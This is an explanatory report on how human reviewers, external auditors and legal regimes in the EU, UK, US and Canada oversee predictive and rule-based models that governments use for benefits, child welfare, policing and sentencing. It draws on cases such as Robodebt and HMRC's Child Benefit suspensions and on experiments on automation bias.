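# Human review and external audit of predictive models used by governments

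## Predictive models in government and what it takes to interrupt a decision

Public bodies use statistical models to help decide which benefit claims to check, which families to visit, how to treat a suspect and where to send police patrols. These predictive governance models produce a score or forecast that officials use to decide something about a person or place. An official usually makes the final decision. Whether that official, or anyone outside the agency, can stop a wrong decision before it hurts someone depends on staffing, authority and timing as well as the quality of the model.

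The main uses are these:

- Benefit fraud scores rank claims by how likely they are to contain fraud or error. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.
- Child-welfare screening ranks children by their risk of maltreatment, so that scarce services reach the highest-risk children first, as Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, describe.
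- Reoffending scores sort suspects or offenders by risk. Police in Durham, in north-east England, deployed one in 2017 with three grades (low, moderate, high), and it guided their choice between charging a suspect and offering a rehabilitation programme, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS, in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025).
- Crime maps forecast where and when offences are likely, and police plan patrols around them.
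- Care-needs classifications turn an assessment of a person into a level of support. Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool puts older people into one of eight funding levels for help at home.

Official descriptions of such systems can be accurate but easy to misread. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation. The minister answered on 22 October 2026 that the department does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. The Universal Credit trial is consistent with that answer, since its model only selects claims for review and a member of staff decides what happens next. But the claimant still faces a review because the model selected their claim.

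### Predictions and rules

Some of the government systems discussed as predictive models do not make predictions. In *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the Netherlands Court of Audit distinguished predictive algorithms ("What's going to happen next?") from prescriptive ones ("What needs to be done?"). Its example of a prescriptive algorithm was a grant scheme for owners of listed houses, in which if-then rules determine who is entitled to money. The predictive algorithms it found included risk scores used to select cases for closer checking. The Dutch foreign ministry, for instance, sorted visa applications into likely successes and complex or high-risk ones before an official looked at them. The auditors warned that such a recommendation may sway the official who receives it.

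HelloCare (2025) reported that Australia's health department insists its care-needs tool is a rule-based process set out in the Aged Care Rules 2025 and is not artificial intelligence, while critics and frontline workers call it a black box. Robodebt, an Australian debt-recovery system, was also rule-based. Between 2016 and 2019, it compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax office data, and discrepancies often led to debt notices.

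Rule-based systems and predictive models go wrong in different ways. A rule-based system produces a wrong result when the rule misstates the law, when the data are wrong, or when somebody's circumstances fall outside what the drafters anticipated. The same facts always give the same answer, so correcting a faulty rule once fixes it for everyone afterwards. A predictive model infers what one person has probably done from what similar people did in the past. Some of its outputs will be wrong even when it works as its builders intended, and no single correction will remove those errors. Because Robodebt was a rule-based system, its error figures can't be used to estimate how often a fraud score is wrong.

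Robodebt's lessons about review also apply to predictive models. According to the EDPS, Robodebt staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but many processed them without checking them properly, under performance targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. There is no reason to expect a caseworker with a quota to treat a statistical score more carefully than a data match. The EDPS counts both kinds of system as automated decision-making.

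### An agency with 2,000 flags

A hypothetical benefits agency scores 50,000 claims a year and flags 2,000 of them for suspension. A flag is an output that marks a case for adverse action. Of these flags, 1,600 are correct and 400 are wrong, where a wrong flag is one that would lead to an unjustified suspension of payment. Reviewers, the officials who examine individual outputs, see every flag and can confirm or override it.

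Three rates describe how well they do:

- The detection rate is the share of wrong flags that reviewers reverse. If they reverse 200 of the 400, it is 50%.
- The false reversal rate is the share of correct flags that they reverse. If they reverse 80 of the 1,600, it is 5%.
- The override rate is the share of all reviewed outputs that they change. Here it is 280 out of 2,000, or 14%.

When one flag in five is wrong, the override rate equals 0.2 times the detection rate plus 0.8 times the false reversal rate, so reviewers with very different accuracy can have the same override rate. A team that overrode 280 flags at random would also have a rate of 14%, but on average it would catch only 56 wrong flags and reverse 224 correct ones.

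| Reviewers | Wrong flags reversed (of 400) | Correct flags reversed (of 1,600) | Override rate | Unjustified suspensions left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catch half the errors | 200 | 80 | 14% | 200 |
| Override at random | 56 | 224 | 14% | 344 |
| Confirm everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 400 |
| Never err | 400 | 0 | 20% | 0 |

The agency can read the override rate from its own log. To calculate the other two, it has to know which flags were wrong, and nobody knows that during normal operation. None of the three covers the 48,000 unflagged claims, which the reviewers never see.

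Assuming that four in five flags are correct is probably too optimistic. Only 21% of Universal Credit reviews identify a payment error, according to Administrative Fairness Lab research cited by IBTimes UK. The comparison is loose, because selecting a claim for review is a milder step than flagging it for suspension.

A reviewer at the invented agency who confirms every flag will be right 80% of the time. That accuracy can encourage automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output despite evidence against it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) notes that the bias is especially likely when a system works reliably, because it is then rational for people to turn to other tasks. Reviewers may therefore be less watchful when the model is better. The EDPS treats a decision as automated in effect if the official accepts the output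 mainly because a machine produced it, though the law has its own tests of when a human counts as involved.

### Reviewers, auditors and citizen panels

Reviewers deal with single cases. A reviewer who reverses a wrong flag before the payment stops has made a case interruption, which stops or changes one decision before that decision does harm. The model keeps running, and its later flags will have the same faults. Ending those faults requires a system interruption, in which someone suspends or withdraws the whole system.

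In an external audit, a body outside the agency that runs a system examines it while it is in use. Auditors can look for patterns that a reviewer working through daily cases could easily miss because no single file contains them, such as whether the 400 wrong flags fall mostly on one group of claimants. The Administrative Fairness Lab, for example, said that earlier tools at the Department for Work and Pensions disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK.

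Some effects would also be invisible to a reviewer with unlimited time. Moon and Guha analyse systems that rank people in categories and serve the categories in order until the budget runs out. Everyone in the category where the budget runs out has an equal chance of being served. Suppose a service has 100 places, with 80 children in the top category and 40 in the next. The top 80 each get a place, and the other 40 share the remaining 20, so each has a one in two chance. If ten more children enter the top category, the chance for those 40 drops to one in four, although nothing about them has changed and a reviewer would find no mistake in any of their files.

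The citizen panel is a group of residents whom the organisers choose by lottery, brief on the system and replace in stages. The panel considers whether the agency should use the system at all, and on what terms. For example, it considers whether 400 unjustified suspensions are acceptable for the sake of 1,600 justified ones, and whether payments should continue while a reviewer looks at the case. Statisticians can help to put such questions clearly, but statistical skill is not enough to answer them. The panel combines public approval with rotation, both of which the EDPS discusses. The EDPS recommends regular external audits and suggests public evaluation and approval before deployment. It also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that auditors and review panels should serve limited terms or rotate, which makes them less likely to come to favour the interests of the institution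 they watch.

Confusing the layers has practical consequences. In April 2026 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman took up the care-needs tool after hundreds of complaints. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reports that the office was examining the complaints and had not opened a direct investigation of the algorithm. A week later the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) described the same exercise as an investigation into the use of the tool. If HelloCare's account is right, the ombudsman could uphold every complaint while the tool went on classifying new applicants as before.

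A crime map gives a case reviewer little to review, because it makes forecasts about places and puts no flag in anyone's file. It might show a raised chance of burglary in a few streets on Friday evening. The Crime Anticipation System, which the Dutch police ran until December 2025, scored squares of 125 by 125 metres, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* entry. A resident whom an officer stops on a street with a raised forecast can complain about the officer, but the forecast is not part of any decision about the resident that a reviewer could reverse.

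A supervisor cannot judge a burglary forecast map wrong from a single square. A square with a one-in-ten chance of burglary will have no burglary on nine evenings out of ten, and on some of those evenings the patrol itself may have kept the burglar away. Errors show up only across thousands of squares and many weeks, so auditors have to look for them. Station staff can ignore the map on a given night, but that changes one patrol plan and not the forecasts. Stopping a faulty map requires changing or withdrawing the whole system.

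### Four conditions for an interruption

Interrupting a wrong decision or a faulty system requires four things. Someone must notice the error, have the authority to act on it, and have the time and information to do so. The action must also take effect before the harm occurs.

Sterz and colleagues list related requirements for the person in charge of oversight: causal power (a real ability to change the system or its effects), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. The last two mostly affect whether the reviewer notices errors and is willing to act on them. A reviewer who is exhausted, or whose targets reward speed, will let errors through however much formal authority they have. Both can partly depend on job design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the same list, suggests that motivating, satisfying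 work makes fitting intentions more likely. The four conditions set out here add timing, because a reviewer can meet every requirement on the Sterz list and still review a decision only after the money has stopped.

Assessors lack the authority to correct Australia's care-needs tool. Guidance from May 2025 allowed them to accept or adjust the tool's results, but the government removed that power before the tool went live in November. An assessor who judges a classification clinically wrong therefore cannot change it, as Lauren Liao explains for the website Aged Care Guide. According to briefing points from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026), delegates formally make the classification decision under the Aged Care Act, but they must follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules. At a Senate inquiry, Senator David Pocock asked what the point of the assessors was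 in that case, as The Medical Republic reports in *What are human assessors good for*.

Outside bodies can lack authority in the same way. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that the regulator had set up an external advisory group but given it no power to alter how the algorithm was applied.

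Formal authority to override a model is also of little use without time and information. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used a profiling algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, each with its own level of support. Client advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when an override was proper, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Sterz and colleagues would call a forbidden override a pseudo-option, because it seems to give the person influence but makes no relevant difference.

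The best-documented recent case of bad timing comes from Britain's tax authority, HMRC, which pays Child Benefit. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, reconstructed it almost week by week in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The system was a data match with no predictive model. The Home Office compared claimants with airline passenger records, and HMRC treated a long apparent absence as a sign that the family might have moved abroad. From August 2025 it opened 23,794 enquiries, stopped each payment at once and wrote to the claimant for proof of residence. HMRC told the auditors that its staff made each suspension by hand, so a human was involved in every decision. By April 2026 it had confirmed 59% of the claimants (roughly 14,000 families) as eligible and 38% of the claims as fraudulent or incorrect. The 59% may be somewhat high, because HMRC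 had by then begun to accept confirmation by telephone without documents.

The staff who suspended the payments did not have the payroll tax information that officers had used in a 2024 pilot. In the pilot, experienced officers first checked payroll tax records for signs of a job in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. HMRC had to rely on temporary staff for the rollout, judged the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process.

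HMRC had no direct measure of how claimants were faring and did not notice the problem until about mid-October, when calls from claimants increased. The suspensions continued even then. The busiest week of the rollout, with 5,240 new enquiries, began on 20 October, and HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of the month.

The National Audit Office found that HMRC changed its process within two to four weeks of problems starting to emerge. Time to interruption is a stricter measure because it runs from the start of the fault until it stops affecting people. By that measure, new suspensions continued for about three months, and many families already affected by the rollout waited longer. HMRC had finished 76% of the enquiries into eligible claimants by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, which left around a thousand families without a final answer at the new year. It had automatically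 reinstated 5,327 payments by mid-November, but those families had already gone without the money.

The same thing would happen at the invented agency if it suspended payments as soon as they were flagged and reviewed them later. All 400 people would lose their money for a while, and with a detection rate of 50%, 200 would get it back. When HMRC restarted in March 2026, it made the payroll check the first step again, began with 50 new cases a week, and gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before stopping any payment.

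## What the law requires of reviewers and audits

HMRC staff stopped each Child Benefit payment by hand. How much that matters legally depends on which kind of law applies. EU and UK data protection law has special rules for decisions a machine makes alone, and they may not apply if an agency puts an official in the process. The EU's AI Act, the White House rules for US federal agencies and Canada's federal directive apply even if an official makes the final decision. All three require human oversight, and providing it does not exempt an agency from their other requirements.

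Agencies subject to data protection law have the most to gain from a purely nominal reviewer, and courts and regulators applying that law have had to decide what counts as genuine review.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and lays down safeguards. A benefits agency will usually need to rely on such a law. Article 22 does not cover crime maps because they are not decisions about individual people.

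The EU Court of Justice considered how far the article reaches in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it told her the score and described the method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the lending decisions.

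The Court held that Article 22 applied to SCHUFA. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, and the judges ruled that a score with such a "determining role" is itself an automated decision. Otherwise people would lose protection, because the credit agency could claim that it only prepared the decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains.

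The ruling closely fits cases where one public body calculates a fraud score and another relies on it to stop payments. It is less clear how it applies when a single agency does both, because the CJEU tied its argument about circumvention to a three-party situation. A court might then ask whether the caseworker really made the decision. How often caseworkers follow the score would be weak evidence either way, since even perfect reviewers at the invented agency would confirm most flags.

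Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an agency must stop taking automated decisions if it has no valid exception. If a law authorises the decisions, that law must at least let people obtain human intervention from the agency, give their side and challenge the decision. Article 22 does not require the intervention to come before a payment stops, and it does not list the powers or information that the reviewing official must have. The EDPS and the Dutch data protection authority have tried to fill in those details through guidance. The GDPR also requires the agency to carry out its own impact assessment before high-risk processing begins, but Article 22 does not require it to commission an outside audit.

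### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and loosened its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026) describes the change as a move from tight restrictions to greater flexibility with safeguards. Organisations must tell people about automated decisions and let them request human intervention or contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which would probably cover many disability benefit models.

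Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explained that phrase in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making), the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
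- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

These criteria apply to every decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because no human is involved in the decisions that go unchecked. Designing the system does not count as involvement in its later decisions. A person must review each decision before the agency applies it, and the agency should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

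HMRC's suspensions would be hard to judge under this draft. Staff acted before each payment stopped, so the timing was formally right. But they did not have the payroll records that officers had used in the pilot, so it is doubtful that they took the relevant data into account. HMRC could also have argued that its data match made no decisions in the first place because it only applied a simple rule set by a human, which the ICO does not regard as making a decision.

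The ICO has reason to doubt what organisations tell it about their reviewers. Its draft impact assessment (ICO, 2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many employers described their recruitment tools as decision support when there was often no meaningful human involvement. That evidence concerns hiring by private employers, so it doesn't show how often the same thing happens in benefits offices.

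The ICO's consultation on its updated guidance on automated decision-making and profiling closed on 29 May 2026 (Freeths, *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*, 2026), and the ICO does not appear to have published a final version. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. According to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026), the code was expected later in the year.

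If a UK agency finds that its reviewers are approving a model's flags without real scrutiny, it must treat the decisions as automated and provide the safeguards required for them. It may be able to continue making decisions this way, but it must stop if it has breached one of the remaining restrictions. An EU agency in the same position would need a law authorising the automated decisions. The UK provisions do not require an external audit.

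### The EU AI Act's postponed duties

The AI Act is more specific about the reviewer's powers, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. The listed uses include deciding eligibility for public benefits and assessing individuals' risk of reoffending. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory and assessment arrangements.

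Three articles of the Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, deal with oversight by the agency:

- Article 14 tells the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and halt the system.
- Article 26 tells the deployer, here the agency, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the agency has reason to believe that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.
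- Article 27 makes public bodies assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment has to describe the human oversight and what the agency will do if a risk materialises, and the agency must notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

Article 26 comes close to requiring an agency to interrupt a system, but it depends on the agency noticing the risk. The Act doesn't require periodic outside audits to look for such risks. For most of the listed public-sector uses, the provider checks its own system against the requirements before release.

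Under the Omnibus, organisations no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, but they must take measures to support its development. In the same law, the European Parliament and Council extended the legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect bias to deployers of high-risk systems, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. An agency may now have a clearer legal basis for using the data it needs to check whether the people it wrongly flags are mostly from one ethnic group.

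### The stop rule for US federal agencies

The clearest instruction to switch off a system is in memorandum M-25-21, issued on 3 April 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, gave agencies 365 days to document minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. Since April 2026, agencies have had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that does not comply.

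Under OMB's memo, AI is high-impact, with or without human oversight, if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that this includes AI that forecasts crime, predicts reoffending, assesses eligibility for benefits or detects fraud against government services. The memo covers only federal agencies, so it does not apply to a city police department's crime map.

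The required practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, human oversight, and a timely human review and appeal for affected people "when appropriate". Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment. After launch, the agency must monitor the system and conduct periodic human review "where feasible". It must also provide periodic "training, assessment, and oversight" for the staff who operate the AI. This is the closest any of these regimes comes to requiring a test of reviewers, but the memo does not specify what to assess, so an agency could probably comply by giving staff a quiz about the software.

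Agencies can avoid the stop rule in three ways. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the same officer certifies them. The agency can also determine that a system presumed to be high-impact isn't, but it must publish a summary of that determination.

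When a commenter doubted OMB's authority to make agencies stop using non-compliant AI under the earlier 2024 memo, OMB (2024) cited the AI in Government Act. The basic approach survived a change of president, and *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the Biden and Trump versions to the same decade of advocacy. But the current memo creates no rights for the public, so a claimant who loses a benefit cannot use it to make the agency switch the model off. Enforcement is up to the agency and the White House. The memo does not require an outside audit, though one may still happen, as it did at the US tax agency.

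### Canada's peer review

Canada is the only one of the five that routinely involves outside experts. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* ranks each system from level I (little or no impact) to level IV (very high impact), using a questionnaire the department fills in. In the 2023 text, systems at levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The department must monitor outcomes on a schedule. Level IV systems also need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, before they can operate.

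The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive covers systems that only support an official's decision. The directive also covers rule-based systems, so it would apply to a Canadian scheme like Australia's Robodebt. The US memo, M-25-21, excludes systems whose behaviour comes only from human-defined rules, so it would not cover a similar American scheme.

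A department must have any system at level II or above peer-reviewed, and must publish the review or a plain-language summary of it before launch. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* calls for at least one expert at levels II and III, and at least two experts with independent reports at level IV. Reviewers check the impact questionnaire and supporting documents, including data quality, bias testing, privacy and security, over perhaps one to three months. They should have access to the model where possible, but do not have to reproduce its outputs.

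The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them. The guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest and recommends experts from outside the department, though they can come from elsewhere in government. A reviewer can report a major issue that calls for substantial changes before launch. The department can reject the recommendation if it gives a reason. A senior official in the department considers the report and the response before launch.

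Once the system is running, the directive allows the government to have outside parties audit proprietary software but does not require it to do so. A breach can lead to any measure that financial administration law allows and the Treasury Board considers appropriate, but it does not automatically suspend the system. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials.

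### What the five regimes leave out

| Regime | Who must review | Powers the reviewer must have | Test of whether reviewers catch errors | Recurring outside audit | Must the agency stop? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR Article 22 | Someone at the agency, if the affected person asks | Not listed in the article | No | No | Yes, if no exception applies |
| UK, 2025 Act and draft guidance | An official in every case, or on request if the decision is automated | Authority to alter the outcome, with training and relevant data | No | No | Only if it breaches a restriction or lacks safeguards |
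| EU AI Act, from December 2027 for listed uses | Trained people whom the agency assigns | Power to reverse outputs and halt the system | No | No | Yes, if it has reason to see a risk |
| US memo M-25-21 | Agency staff, plus an internal reviewer of the impact assessment | "Suitable" oversight, without a list of powers | Staff assessment, content unspecified | No | Yes, unless a waiver or exemption applies |
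| Canada's directive, 2023 text | An official at levels III and IV | Making the final decision | No, though level IV departments must verify that staff completed training | No, only peer review before launch | Not automatically |

None of the five requires an agency to measure its reviewers' detection rate. Suppose the invented agency trains its reviewers, gives them full authority and the whole file, and has them record a reason for each of the 2,000 flags. That would satisfy most of the ICO's draft criteria. If the reviewers then confirmed every flag, a regulator might question the override rate of zero. If they overrode flags at random, the problem would be harder to spot, because their override rate could match that of a team that catches half the errors.

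In an assessment before launch, even a very good peer reviewer can judge only a plan, because there are no live flags or reviewed cases yet. The law leaves later checks mostly to the agency. Some other areas of law do require recurring outside audits, such as New York City's rules for hiring software.

A check before launch could miss later changes to how a system is used. An assessor who examined HMRC's 2024 pilot would not have seen the process used in the rollout, for which HMRC brought in temporary staff and postponed the payroll check. M-25-21 would call for a reassessment after a "significant modification", which can include a change in the conditions of use, and Canada's directive requires an update when a system's functionality or scope changes. Under both, the agency initially decides whether a new staffing plan counts as such a change.

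## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Many other policies, like the five regimes, leave reviewers untested. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance, court rulings and the manuals of American risk tools. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. None requires agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to test whether their staff can oversee it.

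Green argues that people can't do what these policies require, and that the policies legitimize systems that agencies shouldn't be using.

### Green's argument and his alternative

Restrictions on solely automated decisions don't cover many of the cases that cause public outcry, because an official already makes the final decision in areas like criminal justice and child welfare. Where people have a right to human intervention after a decision, they must request it themselves, and many lack the knowledge or means to do so.

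Rules that require "meaningful" review are stricter, but Green doubts that their usual requirements work. Authority to override doesn't help if people override the wrong cases, and he says most research shows that they do. Understanding the system may not help either. In some of the experiments he cites, explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong, and greater transparency made them worse at finding a model's errors. Reviewers who were trained and explicitly told to verify a system still showed automation bias. Under the ICO's 2026 draft, reviewers mainly need authority, understanding and attention to all the relevant data, so if Green is right, an agency could follow the draft closely and still catch few wrong flags.

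He attributes the difficulty to agencies choosing a model because it predicts better than their staff, then asking the same staff to pick out its bad predictions.

Green's concern about legitimacy would remain even if reviewers were good at oversight. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, since a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

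Reviewers can also take the blame for their superiors' choices. Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a false facial recognition match. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed the investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer.

Green doesn't propose removing reviewers. He wants the agency to justify the algorithm in writing before adopting it, and the justification has to cover three things about the system:

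- whether the use is one that no safeguard could make acceptable
- how much individual judgement the decision needs
- how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes

If the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little judgement, the algorithm can mostly decide, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people keep deciding by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if tests show that it improves their decisions. Those tests would start with laypeople in a laboratory and move on to the staff who will use the system.

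The agency would then publish its justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it before the system could launch. Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a local precedent, where city departments need the City Council's approval to use surveillance technology. The hypothetical benefits agency would have to test its reviewers on sample files before suspending anyone's benefits, and residents or councillors would see the results. Green concedes that getting the public to take part in such decisions is still an open problem.

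### Experiments with a known right answer

A laboratory experiment can count reviewers' mistakes directly because the researchers know the right answers. Green bases part of his case on experiments with risk scores that he ran with Yiling Chen. He reports that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but that people usually misjudge when and how to depart from it, and that racial bias affects how they use it. In later work on simulated government decisions, he and Chen found that seeing a risk score led people to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations. Such a reviewer might predict reoffending more accurately but make worse decisions, for example by giving too little thought to how detention affects a defendant who has not been convicted.

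In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict how American high school pupils had done in a national maths test. Participants saw 20 profiles, each with nine facts about a pupil, and received a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers let 184 participants adjust the recommendation and had the other 108 submit it unchanged. Participants earned more money for accurate predictions but got no feedback on their accuracy during the experiment.

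Participants' adjustments made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Participants changed 63% of the recommendations overall, but they changed 60% of the badly wrong ones, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the rest. They also made smaller corrections to the badly wrong ones.

The result about large errors is partly due to the design of the task. Participants had the same nine facts as the model. Recommendations were badly wrong when a pupil scored far above or below what those facts suggested, which participants couldn't see. Sele and Chugunova caution that results may depend on reviewers' expertise and information. Their experiment is good evidence that people will change recommendations without grounds and feel more confident in the result, but much weaker evidence that a caseworker would miss an error when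 documents in the claimant's file contradict it.

In a larger experiment, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 professionals who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game that tested whether they repaid a loan. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

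One group of 460 participants chose without help. Another 474 received advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and 477 received advice from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had and showed them what it favoured.

Participants followed the fair and generic models equally often. Even when the model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still affected their choices. Professionals without AI favoured women, those with the fair model favoured neither men nor women, and those with the generic model favoured men. The generic model also led participants to discriminate against Italians, and the fair model did not remove bias by nationality. The European Commission (2025)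 concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

A high override rate doesn't show that reviewers have kept a model's bias out of their decisions, because the model can shift the results for a whole group of applicants by swaying a small share of them. These professionals disagreed with the generic model often, and an agency that looked only at that rate would have thought them very independent.

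Other researchers have found that people rely on AI selectively, when it supports what they already believe, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call selective adherence in their work on public-sector decision-making. If benefits reviewers behave this way, they will look least carefully at flags on the kinds of claimant they already distrust. The Joint Research Centre's evidence is mixed. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants followed the generic model more when they shared its preferences, but in their main analysis participants' preferences had about as much influence with AI as without it.

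### Screeners, judges and admissions officers

The most encouraging field evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They see a score that predicts how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. A glitch produced wrong scores for some reports, which let researchers study how staff responded to errors. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* that De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found staff were less likely to follow the score when it misstated the risk, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Green also cites the study as an exception to the general pattern.

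The screeners only partly resisted the wrong scores, and their decisions don't show what share of the errors they noticed. A wrong score doesn't always lead to a wrong decision, because a family with an inflated score may still need a visit.

Cheng and colleagues (2022) later compared the screeners' decisions in Allegheny with what the algorithm alone would have done. They found that the screeners cut the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were sent for investigation from 20% to 9%. That is a large change, but we can't tell from it which of the changed decisions were right.

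The evidence on judges is less favourable. Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when setting the terms of a defendant's release before trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) explains that the PSA separately scores the risk that a defendant will miss court and the risk that they will commit a new crime, each on six levels, and adds a yes-or-no warning for violent crime. A fixed formula then combines these scores with local considerations, such as how much risk the jurisdiction will tolerate, to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

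In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial in which judges received the PSA in some cases and not in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) analysed the results and, according to Lee and colleagues, found that the PSA had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. This is reassuring about automation bias in that courthouse, but because the judges barely responded to the tool, the trial reveals little about whether they can correct it. The trial also had no arm in which the tool decided alone, so it is hard to say whether the judges did better than the PSA would have done.

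*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) examines the quality of judges' overrides. The data come from one US city and start in October 2016, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers developed quasi-experimental methods, which use naturally occurring variation instead of a randomised trial.

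Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The evidence suggests that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to very striking events.

This is the strongest evidence for Green's view that people can't do the task, because it concerns experienced officials making real decisions. But some people evidently can do it, which qualifies that view. A court that reported only one average for all its judges would hide both facts.

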